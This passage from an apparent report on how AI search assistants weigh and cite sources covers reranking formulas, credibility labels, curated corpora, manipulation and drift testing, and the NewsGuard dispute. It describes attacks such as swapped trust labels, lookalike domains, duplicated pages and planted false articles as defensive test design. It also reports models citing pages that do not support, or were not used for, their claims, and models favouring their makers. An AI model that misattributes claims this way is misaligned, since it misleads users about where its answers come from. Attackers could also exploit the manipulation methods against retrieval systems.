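Adila and colleagues say the method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable, which they consider rare. That may be true of ordinary searches, but the assumption is much less reassuring for data voids. If a search returns only unreliable pages, no method based on agreement can recover the truth without outside information, such as a few verified facts or evidence of who owns the sites.

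### Where the weight acts

Once a source has a weight, software can use it to rank documents before the model reads them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple formula:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

The reliabilities are set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages and 0.30 for AI-generated ones. Suppose the newspaper's tram report has a similarity of 0.85 and the transport authority's spring page has 0.80. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.72, so the transport authority's page ranks first even though its date is wrong. The formula therefore has the same weakness as the instruction "Prefer official sources", but it applies the preference every time.

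The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The reliabilities contain no information about a document's subject, so the gain probably occurred because the relevant documents in this small collection tended to come from highly rated types.

Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims, and all ten were correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Even so, reranking reduced their share of the top five only from 32% to 28% (from 16 places to 14 across the ten questions). It improved the results for four questions, worsened them for two and made no difference for four. A misleading page that closely matches the question can still outrank a reputable page on another subject. For example, a user-generated page with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.32, while a peer-reviewed paper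 with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.29. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who obtains a false "government" label escapes the penalty entirely. Lookalike newspapers similarly try to pass as trusted sources.

A credibility weight can also be applied inside the model. Language models have attention heads, components that determine how strongly each word draws on earlier words. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the attention paid to each document by its credibility score, rescaled so that the least credible document in the set scores 0 and the most credible scores 1. It does this only in the heads that contributed most to wrong answers, identified using 100 examples. Changing every head worked less well.

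Models received four accurate documents and one false one per question, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored each document's credibility. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on one set of questions.

| Method | Llama 2 13B (2023) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Scores stated in the prompt | 11.2 | 24.2 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 23.7 | 26.6 |
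| Attention scaled by score | 25.1 | 30.7 |
| No false document present | 28.9 | 33.1 |

Enforcing the scores worked better than stating them in the prompt. But Llama 3 made much better use of the stated scores than Llama 2, so the gap may be smaller in today's models. Removing documents achieved most of the benefit of scaling attention. This matters to operators who use a commercial model through an API, because they can filter documents but usually can't change the model's attention.

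With perfect credibility scores, scaling attention raised Llama 3's result to 36.9%, higher than with no false document. Deng and colleagues suggest this happened because some false documents included the right answer in a denial, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein". The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document zero attention in the chosen heads, even if it scores 9 out of 10 and the others score 10.

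A third option is to train the model to use credibility labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, built about 15,000 training examples in which each document had a high, medium or low label. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that used the labels to reach the known answer, and the researchers trained small models on those explanations. In their tests, a document's label also took account of its age and source:

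credibility = min(max(relevance − periods elapsed, 1), source reliability)

Each quantity except the number of periods elapsed runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Suppose a user asks about the tram line in July, the period is one month, and the authority published its page in April. The page's relevance falls from 3 to 1, so its credibility is low despite its official source. The newspaper's recent report keeps its relevance of 3 and would rank higher as long as its source reliability is at least medium. The formula would rank the tram sources correctly, but it would also lower the credibility of old pages about facts that haven't changed.

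In a test where three quarters of the documents were fake news, a Mistral 7B model answered 20.4% of questions correctly without credibility labels and 31.5% with labels in the prompt. A version that Pan and colleagues trained to use the labels reached 61.3%. Without that training, labels could also reduce accuracy, as they did for the much larger Llama 2 70B, whose score fell from 43.0% to 27.9%.

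However, every label in that test described its source correctly. A model trained to rely on labels may do worse than an untrained one when an attacker obtains a high-credibility label. Su and colleagues found that swapping labels could change a model's verdict even when the evidence stayed the same.

Pan and colleagues also found that their trained model usually did better than models that discarded documents with low credibility labels. Labels are imprecise, and a discarded document may contain the answer. In the earlier example of an engineer's blog with a scan of the official inspection report, the model could still use the scan if the blog were given a low weight instead of being discarded.

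### Training a model to ignore repetition

A correct weight for each source achieves little if the model believes a claim more because it appears twice. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, to respond to repeated information as it would to a single copy. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a student to match its answers. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, had two parts:

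loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's input contains each claim once in both parts. The student's input is the same in the first part but repeats one claim in the second. If the teacher gives the government's claim a probability of 60%, the student should also give it 60%, even when the competing claim appears twice. The first part keeps training from fixing the repetition problem by erasing the student's source preferences.

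The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media accounts. They also told the trained model to consider the credibility of sources. When a government claim competed with an unattributed claim that appeared twice, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a 79.2% reduction. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When the competing claim came from social media, the reduction was similar, and the model's preference for the government claim grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

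A loss that keeps the model's original preferences is only as good as those preferences. The training also doesn't reward the model for distinguishing copies from independent corroboration, even though two independent posts should have twice the weight of one.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have been simpler in this experiment. On the web, however, deleting them without regard to source could remove a source that independently confirms a claim. It is unclear whether the training would work on ordinary web pages or in larger models.

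### Restricting the assistant to vetted sources

The strictest option is to limit the assistant to pre-approved sources. This can have drawbacks, as the Icelandic service Evrópuvefur shows. From May to July 2026, five social science students with knowledge of European affairs reviewed answers based on its curated corpus and answers based on open web search. Einarsson and colleagues collected 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The students judged each answer as a whole and flagged any sources they considered unfit.

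| | Open web search | Curated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 35% (65 of 187) | 6% (16 of 262) |
| Available reasons for a flag | Untrustworthy or irrelevant | Outdated |
| Evaluations finding the question answered | 91.5% | 48.5% |

The two flag rates are not directly comparable because reviewers had different reasons to choose from. The web figure also depends on the number of sources per answer. Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of all cited sources. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness, most often because the page was partisan or an opinion piece. The model cited these sources even though the system prompt listed preferred domains and told it to avoid such pages.

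The corpus version answered fewer questions mainly because the corpus lacked material. Of the corpus answers that reviewers found didn't address the question, 87% stated that the articles didn't contain enough information, which is a fairly good way for a public service to fail. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, 82 were answered only with web search and 8 only with the corpus.

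Among evaluations that found the question answered, reviewers considered 87% of corpus answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of web answers. Factual accuracy was similar, at 89% and 85%. But the questions answered from the corpus may have been easier, so this comparison doesn't show that corpus answers would still be better if the corpus covered more.

About 65 of every 100 web answers had no flagged source, and reviewers found that 93% of those addressed the question. By this rough calculation, web search gave about 60 useful answers with no flagged source, compared with fewer than 49 from the corpus. On this count, web search did better even for an operator who rejects every answer with a flagged source.

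But the operator would have to know which answers to reject, and can't tell that from how fluent they are. Web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question, reading well or avoiding invented claims. Reviewers considered fewer of them publishable (47%, compared with 81% of the other web answers), so an editor reading the whole answer would catch some of them. An automatic check of each source might catch more, but Einarsson and colleagues only propose such a check.

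The flags are also individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure how often they would agree. Reviewers could see whether an answer came from the corpus or the web, which may have influenced them.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding Evrópuvefur's own articles to the sources that web search may use. Alternatively, the assistant could search those articles first and turn to the web only when they don't suffice, with a notice showing the reader which happened. Either arrangement could recover much of the missing coverage, but the service would still have to keep its articles up to date. With the second, the model might rely on a 2012 article that no longer answers the question and never search for a newer one.

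## How can a source-trust policy be tested for manipulation and drift?

The Icelandic reviews showed that an answer's fluency is a poor guide to whether its sources are sound. An operator testing a source-trust policy therefore has to check the sources and claims directly. The test should reveal whether outsiders can exploit the policy, and it should be easy enough to repeat, because a policy that works now may fail within months.

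### Write the policy as claims that can fail

"Prefer official sources" can't fail a test, because it doesn't specify which answers would break it. For the tram line, an operator might replace it with four claims:

- If an official page and a blog give the same date, the assistant cites the official page.
- If a later report explains why an official date changed, the assistant gives the later date.
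- If ten pages copy one announcement, the assistant gives it no more weight than a single copy.
- If the search finds nothing reliable, the assistant tells the user so.

Su and colleagues set the rule that trust labels may change a model's confidence and searching but not its verdict. Because other rules are defensible, they reported outright reversals separately so that readers who prefer a looser rule can use the results. The operator should decide which changes are acceptable before the test, because otherwise almost any result can be counted as a pass.

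### Record each step separately

For every question, the log should contain the search queries, the pages the search returned, the pages the model opened, the pages it cited and the claims it accepted. A failure can start at any of these steps, and the fix depends on where it starts.

A log of an assistant's intermediate steps can help explain which pages it cites. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) recorded these steps while sending 651 questions about US home internet 13 times to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's model, the small GPT-5.4 nano, consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited only pages that its own search had returned. How often and how high a page appeared in those results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the wording, structure and age of the pages explained 2.8%.

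The accepted claims need their own column because some have no source in the log. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, no cited page named that brand. Many of these brands probably came from the model's training data.

Outsiders can't always see every step. Gemini's developer interface returns the queries and the sources used but no ranked list of results, and Chen and Koudas couldn't replay Perplexity's searches at all. But an operator who runs the search step can log everything.

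### Run it with and without the instruction, then attack it

The basic test is to ask the assistant the same questions with and without the instruction. The two versions should differ in only one way, unlike those in the Icelandic test, which removed the domain list together with other advice. Alternating the versions within the same hour also helps, since search results may change from week to week.

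A test also needs to control the order of the pages. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in every position, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. Rotating the order, as Song and colleagues did with their search results, keeps testers from mistaking a position effect for trust.

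The operator can edit saved search results to imitate an attack. Publishing false pages on the web would be more realistic, but their content may persist after the test ends. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment that queried ten AI search platforms daily for 15 days and deleted its test articles after day 11. Some platforms kept citing the deleted articles.

The table applies five manipulations to the tram question.

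| Manipulation | Tram example | Expected result under the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | The authority's page gets the label "low trust" and a blog gets "high trust" | Same date, perhaps with different confidence |
| Repeated copies | The authority's spring announcement appears on ten sites | Same date as with one copy |
| Lookalike domain | A false date appears at an address resembling the authority's | No credit for being official |
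| False claim, trusted name | The newspaper's report gives 21 June, but other pages show passengers boarding only on 28 June | 28 June |
| True claim, distrusted name | A blog gives 28 June and links to the operator's log of the first journey | 28 June |

The last two manipulations are fair only if the results contain evidence that settles the matter. If a reputable newspaper gives a false date and nothing contradicts it, it is reasonable to believe the newspaper. Xu and colleagues wrote a template for a hard version of this test. It attributes misleading statements to a biography in the journal *Nature* and to "verified documents". Another of their templates sets widely repeated claims against supposedly verified records.

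An operator who adjusts the policy after each test should keep some manipulations out of those tests and use them for a later check. Su and colleagues trained a model with an added reward for giving the same correct verdict before and after a label swap. The reward helped with swaps, which were part of the training, but not with changes that weren't, such as removing the labels. A prompt tuned against one attack may likewise fail against another.

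Edited search results can't test the search step, so the operator still needs live runs to check whether a lookalike site reaches the results.

### Two error rates

The attacks produce two kinds of error, and the operator should report a rate for each:

false acceptance rate = false claims accepted ÷ false claims shown

true rejection rate = true claims rejected ÷ true claims shown

An operator needs to report both the false acceptance rate (the share of false claims the assistant believes) and the true rejection rate (the share of true claims it rejects), because an assistant can get a perfect score on either one without evaluating claims at all. An assistant that believes everything has a false acceptance rate of 100% and a true rejection rate of 0%, and one that believes nothing has the reverse.

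Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review statistical claims one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 caught every impossible margin of error, but this is less impressive because all six models also criticised every valid claim. The researchers therefore counted how often a model named the specific flaw. For the hardest flaw, a significance figure smaller than the study's method could produce, the models named it between 0% and 23% of the time.

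The test also needs true and false claims from both trusted and distrusted sources. If every false claim comes from a blog and every true one from a newspaper, an assistant that judges claims only by the source's name makes no errors. Such imbalances arise easily. In the data Su and colleagues used for training, every claim with a low-trust source was labeled "refuted". If the test instead has equal numbers of true and false claims from each type of source, the same assistant would get everything right in two of the four groups and everything wrong in the other two. An average over the groups would hide this, so the operator should report both error rates separately for trusted and distrusted sources.

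A stricter policy usually accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. Suppose an assistant evaluates 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Policy A accepts 20 of the false claims (20%) and rejects 18 of the true ones (2%). The stricter policy B accepts 5 of the false claims (5%) and rejects 135 of the true ones (15%). Policy B therefore accepts 15 fewer false claims but rejects 117 more true ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile for claims about drug doses, but probably not for claims about tram times.

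An assistant can also decline to give a verdict. The operator should count these refusals separately, because they don't spread a false claim, but they also don't help a user who needed the correct answer.

### Why citation counts are not enough

Counting citations to approved domains is easy to automate, but it doesn't show whether the cited page was good, whether it supported the statement or whether the model used it. Three benchmarks and experiments from 2026 address these questions. Earlier tests were simpler. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of 1,600 queries in which eight search tools were given excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The test could detect a wrong or invented link but not a poor source.

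*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the quality of the pages themselves. The researchers put 100 questions to 12 systems, including chatbots, Google Search and search tools built for AI, and collected 3,996 pages. A language model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the publisher's standing. GPT-5, from 2025, had the highest weighted score, 89.1 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4.

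The small gaps among those 11 deserve little weight. Jin and colleagues checked their automatic ratings against human ratings of only 45 pages, and one of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third. The automatic ratings differed most from the human ones on freshness, by 0.91 points on average, and freshness is the criterion that should catch the transport authority's outdated page. The benchmark also covers only pages in a system's final answer, so it can't show which pages a model read and left out.

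Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, also checked whether the page supported the answer. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Ten models from five companies answered them, and the researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could. This gave them 761,495 citations to evaluate. A language model, whose judgements agreed well with those of human annotators, scored each citation on three points:

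- whether the page's purpose suited the question (5.1% failed);
- whether the type of source suited the subject (27.1% failed);
- whether the sentence was faithful to the page (30.6% failed).

Models that chose suitable sources often did badly at representing them accurately, and vice versa. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. GPT-5 led the SourceBench ranking for source quality, so an operator who measured only where the links went would have picked it despite its frequent misattributions.

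The number of citations makes these failure rates look more precise than they are. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the distinct addresses, and forums were especially likely to block them. They argue that the true failure rates are therefore higher. That is plausible for unsuitable sources but less clear for faithfulness, because an accurate sentence could look invented if the page had changed or downloaded incompletely. The suitability score also depends on the type of publication and the subject, not on the author, so it would penalize a doctor's careful blog along with a careless one, as a ban on blogs does.

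### Did the cited page cause the statement?

A page can support a statement without having influenced it. For example, a model might produce the tram line's opening date, 28 June, from its training data and then cite the newspaper's report, which gives the same date. Researchers call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the statement and helped to produce it. This matters for a source-trust policy because an assistant could cite only approved sites while taking its claims from training data.

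In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models use the retrieved passages when they answer. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. They tested six small open-weight models from 2024, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 800 questions each.

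Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share mostly rose with model size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so readers couldn't tell where a claim came from by whether it had a citation.

Programs that check whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at telling claims from the model's memory apart from claims that came from the passages. A current language model could probably spot the contradiction that the false date creates, but this would be of limited use outside the experiment, because a model that answers from memory will usually choose a page that matches its answer, so there is no contradiction to find.

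van Dort and Heuss offer a partial explanation. They compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it had a relevant document and when it had an irrelevant one. Its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. In this small model, at least, the answer and its citation seem to come about by partly separate routes.

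An operator can adapt the method to saved search results. If the assistant still answers 28 June after every page has been edited to say 5 July, the date came from memory. Three details affect the result:

- The size of the change matters. Qwen2.5-14B relied on memory for 8.5% of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years away and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away.
- The edit must cover page titles. Abbas and colleagues first changed only the text of the passages, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
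- The model may notice. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false date, gave the date it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong.

An operator should record such objections as a separate outcome, because telling the user about the conflict is arguably the best response when the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training.

### How many answers does a test need?

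A small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose list compliance was 20% in spring and the operator wants to notice if it falls to 15%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of citations for each run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

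The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

The formula assumes that the citations are independent, but citations in the same answer come from the same search. If one goes to a listed site, the others are more likely to as well. With m citations per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the operator has to multiply the number by

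1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six citations per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so each run needs about 1,800 citations, or 300 answers.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and operators should estimate it from their own logs. But citation errors do seem to cluster. In data from Seo and colleagues, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented their source, and its answers averaged 12.7 citations. If the errors were independent, about 83% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 62.9%, which is consistent with errors tending to occur together, although differences in the number of citations per answer probably explain some of the gap.

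By this calculation, the Icelandic test was large enough to show its nine-point rise clearly. Assuming the same correlation, each run was equivalent to a little over 700 independent citations. But a test of that size would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%.

Asking one question ten times doesn't replace asking ten different questions. Song and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole requests at random, keeping all the comparisons that belonged to each one, and recalculating their results many times to see how much they varied. The same method works for answers and their citations.

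A perfect score also calls for caution. If an assistant accepts none of 100 independent false claims, its true rate of accepting such claims could still be as high as about 3%.

### Four kinds of drift

A policy that passes its tests can later stop working even if nobody changes it, because the prompt, the model, the search index or the sources can drift. Testing for each kind of drift requires a different comparison.

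| What changed | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A colleague adds a line about being concise | Old and new prompts, with the same model and saved pages |
| Model | The provider replaces the model behind a product name | Old and new models, with the same prompt and saved pages |
| Search index | The search engine drops or reorders pages | Old and new results for the same saved queries |
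| Sources | A newspaper's domain gets a new owner | Old and new text and ownership for the same address |

To test the index, the operator should send saved queries straight to the search engine. Otherwise the model writes new queries, which alone may change the results. Chen and Koudas found that the queries ChatGPT's model wrote for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. Once the provider has withdrawn an old model, the operator can test for a change of model only by comparing new answers with saved ones, so it helps to save answers from the beginning.

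A source can change while keeping its name and address. An updated version of *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares 69 Grokipedia articles in November 2025 and September 2026. Their average length barely changed, but the share of citations going to news fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the share going to encyclopedias and similar reference works rose by 2.5 points. An assistant that trusted Grokipedia equally at both dates would have relied on a somewhat different mix of evidence.

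Other sources disappear. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of a model's citations led to unreachable pages. In one case a model cited an excellent source, a US government climate assessment, but the user couldn't check it because the government had shut down the web address months earlier.

### How much citations change over time

To recognise drift, an operator has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity 32 German-language questions about consumer products and property every day from late January to 20 March 2026. They measured overlap as the number of sources two answers share, divided by the number of different sources across the two. If each answer cites six sources and they share three, the overlap is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33.

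From one day to the next, the average overlap was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic. When the researchers repeated the questions up to ten times within a day, the overlap was about the same, between 0.32 and 0.43. Nearly all of the daily change was therefore noise, and an operator who compared one answer from Monday with one from Tuesday would learn almost nothing about drift.

Averaging out the noise reveals slower changes. Chen and Koudas collected answers to their 651 questions for 90 days, from June to September 2026, and grouped the answers into two-week periods. They measured how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website carried over from one period to another.

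| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Within a single period, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable, so much of the pattern had disappeared after two weeks and most of it after ten. The Perplexity figures are weak evidence because Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The study also used small models and only commercial questions, so citations on history or law may well be more stable.

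Some turnover in cited sources is healthy. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that, on time-sensitive questions, the relative frequency of cited pages halved with each additional 39 days of age. An assistant that favours recent pages will keep replacing its sources as new ones appear, even if its policy works perfectly. The operator should therefore monitor error rates and types of source as well as individual pages.

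Stability also varies between questions. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes asking a research assistant the same questions twice. For one question, 21 of the 22 original references appeared again, but for another, only 13 of 38 did. If a test uses only a few questions, whether an assistant looks stable could easily depend on which ones were chosen.

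### The broadcaster that appeared only in the test

The Icelandic study also shows that a test setup can produce different citations from the production system. The production system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, in 287 web-search answers, but the model cited it 50 times in each run of the domain-list test by Einarsson and colleagues.

Chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if all 50 citations in the run with the list had come from ten of its 275 answers, the probability of finding none in 287 similar answers would be about 1 in 40,000. The test also differed from the production system in other ways. The production system relied heavily on Útvarp Saga, and the news outlets it cited had audiences politically to the right of the Icelandic population. In the test, Útvarp Saga was rare and the audiences matched the population.

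Both setups used the same model, questions and search service, with nearly the same prompt. Einarsson and colleagues identify two differences. In production, the model wrote its references into its answer and software extracted them afterwards, whereas the test used a separate citation list and followed each link to its final page. The runs were also a few days apart.

Ordinary drift over a few days seems the less likely cause, because overlap changed little from day to day in the study by Schulte and colleagues. A sudden change in how the search service handled RÚV's site could still be the cause. The citation format could have affected which sources the model cited, or only which citations the software recorded. If the extraction step missed links to RÚV, the production system may have cited the broadcaster all along. Running both formats on the same day and checking a sample of the answers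 by hand would help separate these explanations.

Whatever its cause, the discrepancy means that the list might have a larger or smaller effect in production than in the test. The comparison with and without the list is still sound for the test setup. An operator should therefore test the exact configuration that users get, including the output format and the software that extracts the links.

### A monitoring routine

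In a workable routine, the operator runs a fixed set of about 300 questions weekly in the production configuration. The set should mix questions whose answers don't change, such as a tram line's opening date, with questions whose answers do, such as the current fare. The changing answers need a dated answer key. Before the routine begins, the operator should run the set several times within a few days to measure how much the results vary by chance.

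With a 5% risk of a false alarm each week, the operator should expect two or three false alarms a year. Repeating the run after each alarm takes little extra work, and if the operator acts only when both runs show the fall, chance alone would trigger action about once in 400 checks.

Each run needs a record of its conditions. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recommends reporting dates, location, product mode, search settings, caching and how the repeated runs were combined. These details matter in the paper's own data, where the results for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, so the second day may have added no new information.

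The operator should also keep a dated copy of every version of the complete prompt, including the tool descriptions and required output format, which people may not think of as part of the prompt. Dated prompts allowed the New York Times to compare versions of Grok on the same 41 questions.

The sources need a separate check, because the assistant can still comply with its list after, for example, a casino advertiser buys a trusted newspaper's expired domain. The operator can catch this by keeping copies of cited pages and regularly checking who owns the listed domains. The operator can also review a monthly list of domains that the assistant has cited for the first time. This list would be short enough for a person to read, and a newly registered "local newspaper" should be easy to spot.

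## Who should decide which sources an assistant trusts?

Somebody has to choose a source-trust policy before a test can show whether an assistant follows it. The AI company currently chooses most of the policy through training and search, and operators add their own instructions and filters. Rating firms, public bodies, crowds and users also have some claim to be involved.

### The AI company and the operator

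Only the AI company can change what a model learned about sources in training, so it can correct a bias that everyone else has to work around. It also sees failures across a huge number of searches and can react quickly. Its record is not all bad. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did.

Forum AI judged the chatbots much more harshly. According to Bloomberg Government, it found that 90% of the four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Most of the failed answers contained no factual error, so they must have failed on bias or source selection, and judgments of those depend more on the evaluator's own idea of balance.

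A stronger objection is that the company is sometimes a party to the dispute. xAI told Grok to distrust outside sources about Grok, and Finke and Casper found that several companies' models were more lenient toward their own makers. Users can't easily check for this, because the companies keep most of their search instructions private.

An operator usually knows its subject and its users better. A hospital employs people who can tell a good clinical guideline from a bad one, and it is responsible for the advice it gives. But some of the available controls are blunt. On OpenAI's business plans, administrators can switch web search on or off for each role, and a member with several roles loses web search if it is off for any of them.

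Operators can have interests to protect, too. A transport authority that ran the tram assistant could use a domain filter to keep out reports of its delays. With almost no effort, it could add a notice that the assistant searches only the authority's site, so that passengers would know to look elsewhere.

Publishers can override any of these parties' choices by withholding their pages. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a control that lets site owners keep their content from grounding Google's AI answers. If careful outlets opt out and propagandists don't, the answers will rest on worse sources even though no one has changed a trust policy.

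### What rating firms provide

On 12 May 2026 NewsGuard announced an upgrade to its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and shows a reliability score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. NewsGuard (2026) said its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", which could suggest that OpenAI and Google had adopted them, but it mentioned no involvement by either company.

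The extension changes what a subscriber sees but doesn't affect what the model reads or writes. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displays TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The warning is useful, but ChatGPT has already used TASS, and anyone without the extension sees the same answer with no warning.

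NewsGuard also runs its own chatbot, where its ratings have much more effect because a low score excludes an outlet from the answers altogether. NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 news sources, and the chatbot draws only on those the company considers generally reliable, including about 12,000 news and information sites.

A third use of source ratings, as training data, is harder to observe. Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, that in February 2023 NewsGuard began offering AI companies its ratings in a form suited to training. A user can ignore a score beside a link, but can hardly notice a preference that a model learned from the same scores.

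The case for using rating firms is that they can investigate what a single article doesn't reveal, such as who owns a site and how often it has been wrong. ChatGPT needed this information about the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. An outside firm also has no stake in making a particular chatbot look good.

NewsGuard has a stake in the problem because it sells a remedy for the errors its audits report. If several assistants relied on one firm's ratings, a single mistaken rating would affect all of them, whereas separate policies would at least lead to different mistakes.

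### Are the ratings biased against conservatives?

Conservative critics have argued for years that NewsGuard's ratings favor left-leaning outlets. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium's main example is that NewsGuard rated *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American broadcaster.

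NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine published, apolitical criteria to every outlet. In a January 2026 filing, it pointed to right-leaning outlets that outscore left-leaning ones and to complaints from the left (NewsGuard, 2026). Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the case.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the ratings are biased. Biased raters could produce an average gap of 25 points, but so could real differences in how the outlets in the sample work. NewsGuard's counterexamples show that right-leaning outlets can score well, but they don't rule out an average bias. Critics on both sides might also be right about different outlets.

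A better test would have fact-checkers with differing politics count the errors in a random sample of each outlet's articles, with the names removed. If right-leaning outlets still scored lower than others with similar error rates, the difference would have to come from the other criteria or from bias.

Even then, people could disagree about the criteria. A firm has to decide how many points an outlet should lose for publishing a falsehood and how many for hiding its owner, and fact-checking can't determine those numbers. A single combined score can place a state newspaper above an independent broadcaster, as in the *China Daily* comparison, although few readers would rely on that newspaper for news about its own government.

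### The US government and source ratings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, took up the critics' complaint. It suspected that advertising agencies had agreed with one another to withhold money from certain publishers. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts". In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*).

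In September 2025 the FTC also approved the merger of Omnicom and IPG, two of the largest ad agencies, on conditions that limit how the merged company buys advertising. According to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, the company may not consider a publisher's viewpoints, including views "as to the veracity of news reporting", unless a client directs it to. The order also restricts buying based on "journalistic standards or ethics established or set by a third party", which is what NewsGuard sells.

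NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, accusing it of punishing the company for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, for the principle that government may not "un-bias" private expression.

In March, the FTC refused to withdraw its demand to NewsGuard. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, argued that it was one of 17 outstanding demands in a broad investigation, and that the other recipients hadn't published what NewsGuard had, so the ratings could not have been the reason for the demand. He also noted that NewsGuard did not claim to have changed anything it published. He wrote that his own earlier remarks were ordinary statements about enforcement priorities.

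In April the FTC and eight states settled with three more advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleged that the agencies had colluded on a common standard against "misinformation", and that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British rating firm, had used this label to cut off funding for disfavoured political views. A federal court approved the orders. The FTC then dropped its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlement had resolved the issue.

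R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* describes this as a welcome retreat by the government. NewsGuard disagreed, with some justification, because the FTC dropped a request for documents after securing restrictions on more of the firm's potential customers. Following a later settlement with Havas, the FTC now has orders covering all of the "Big Six" agencies.

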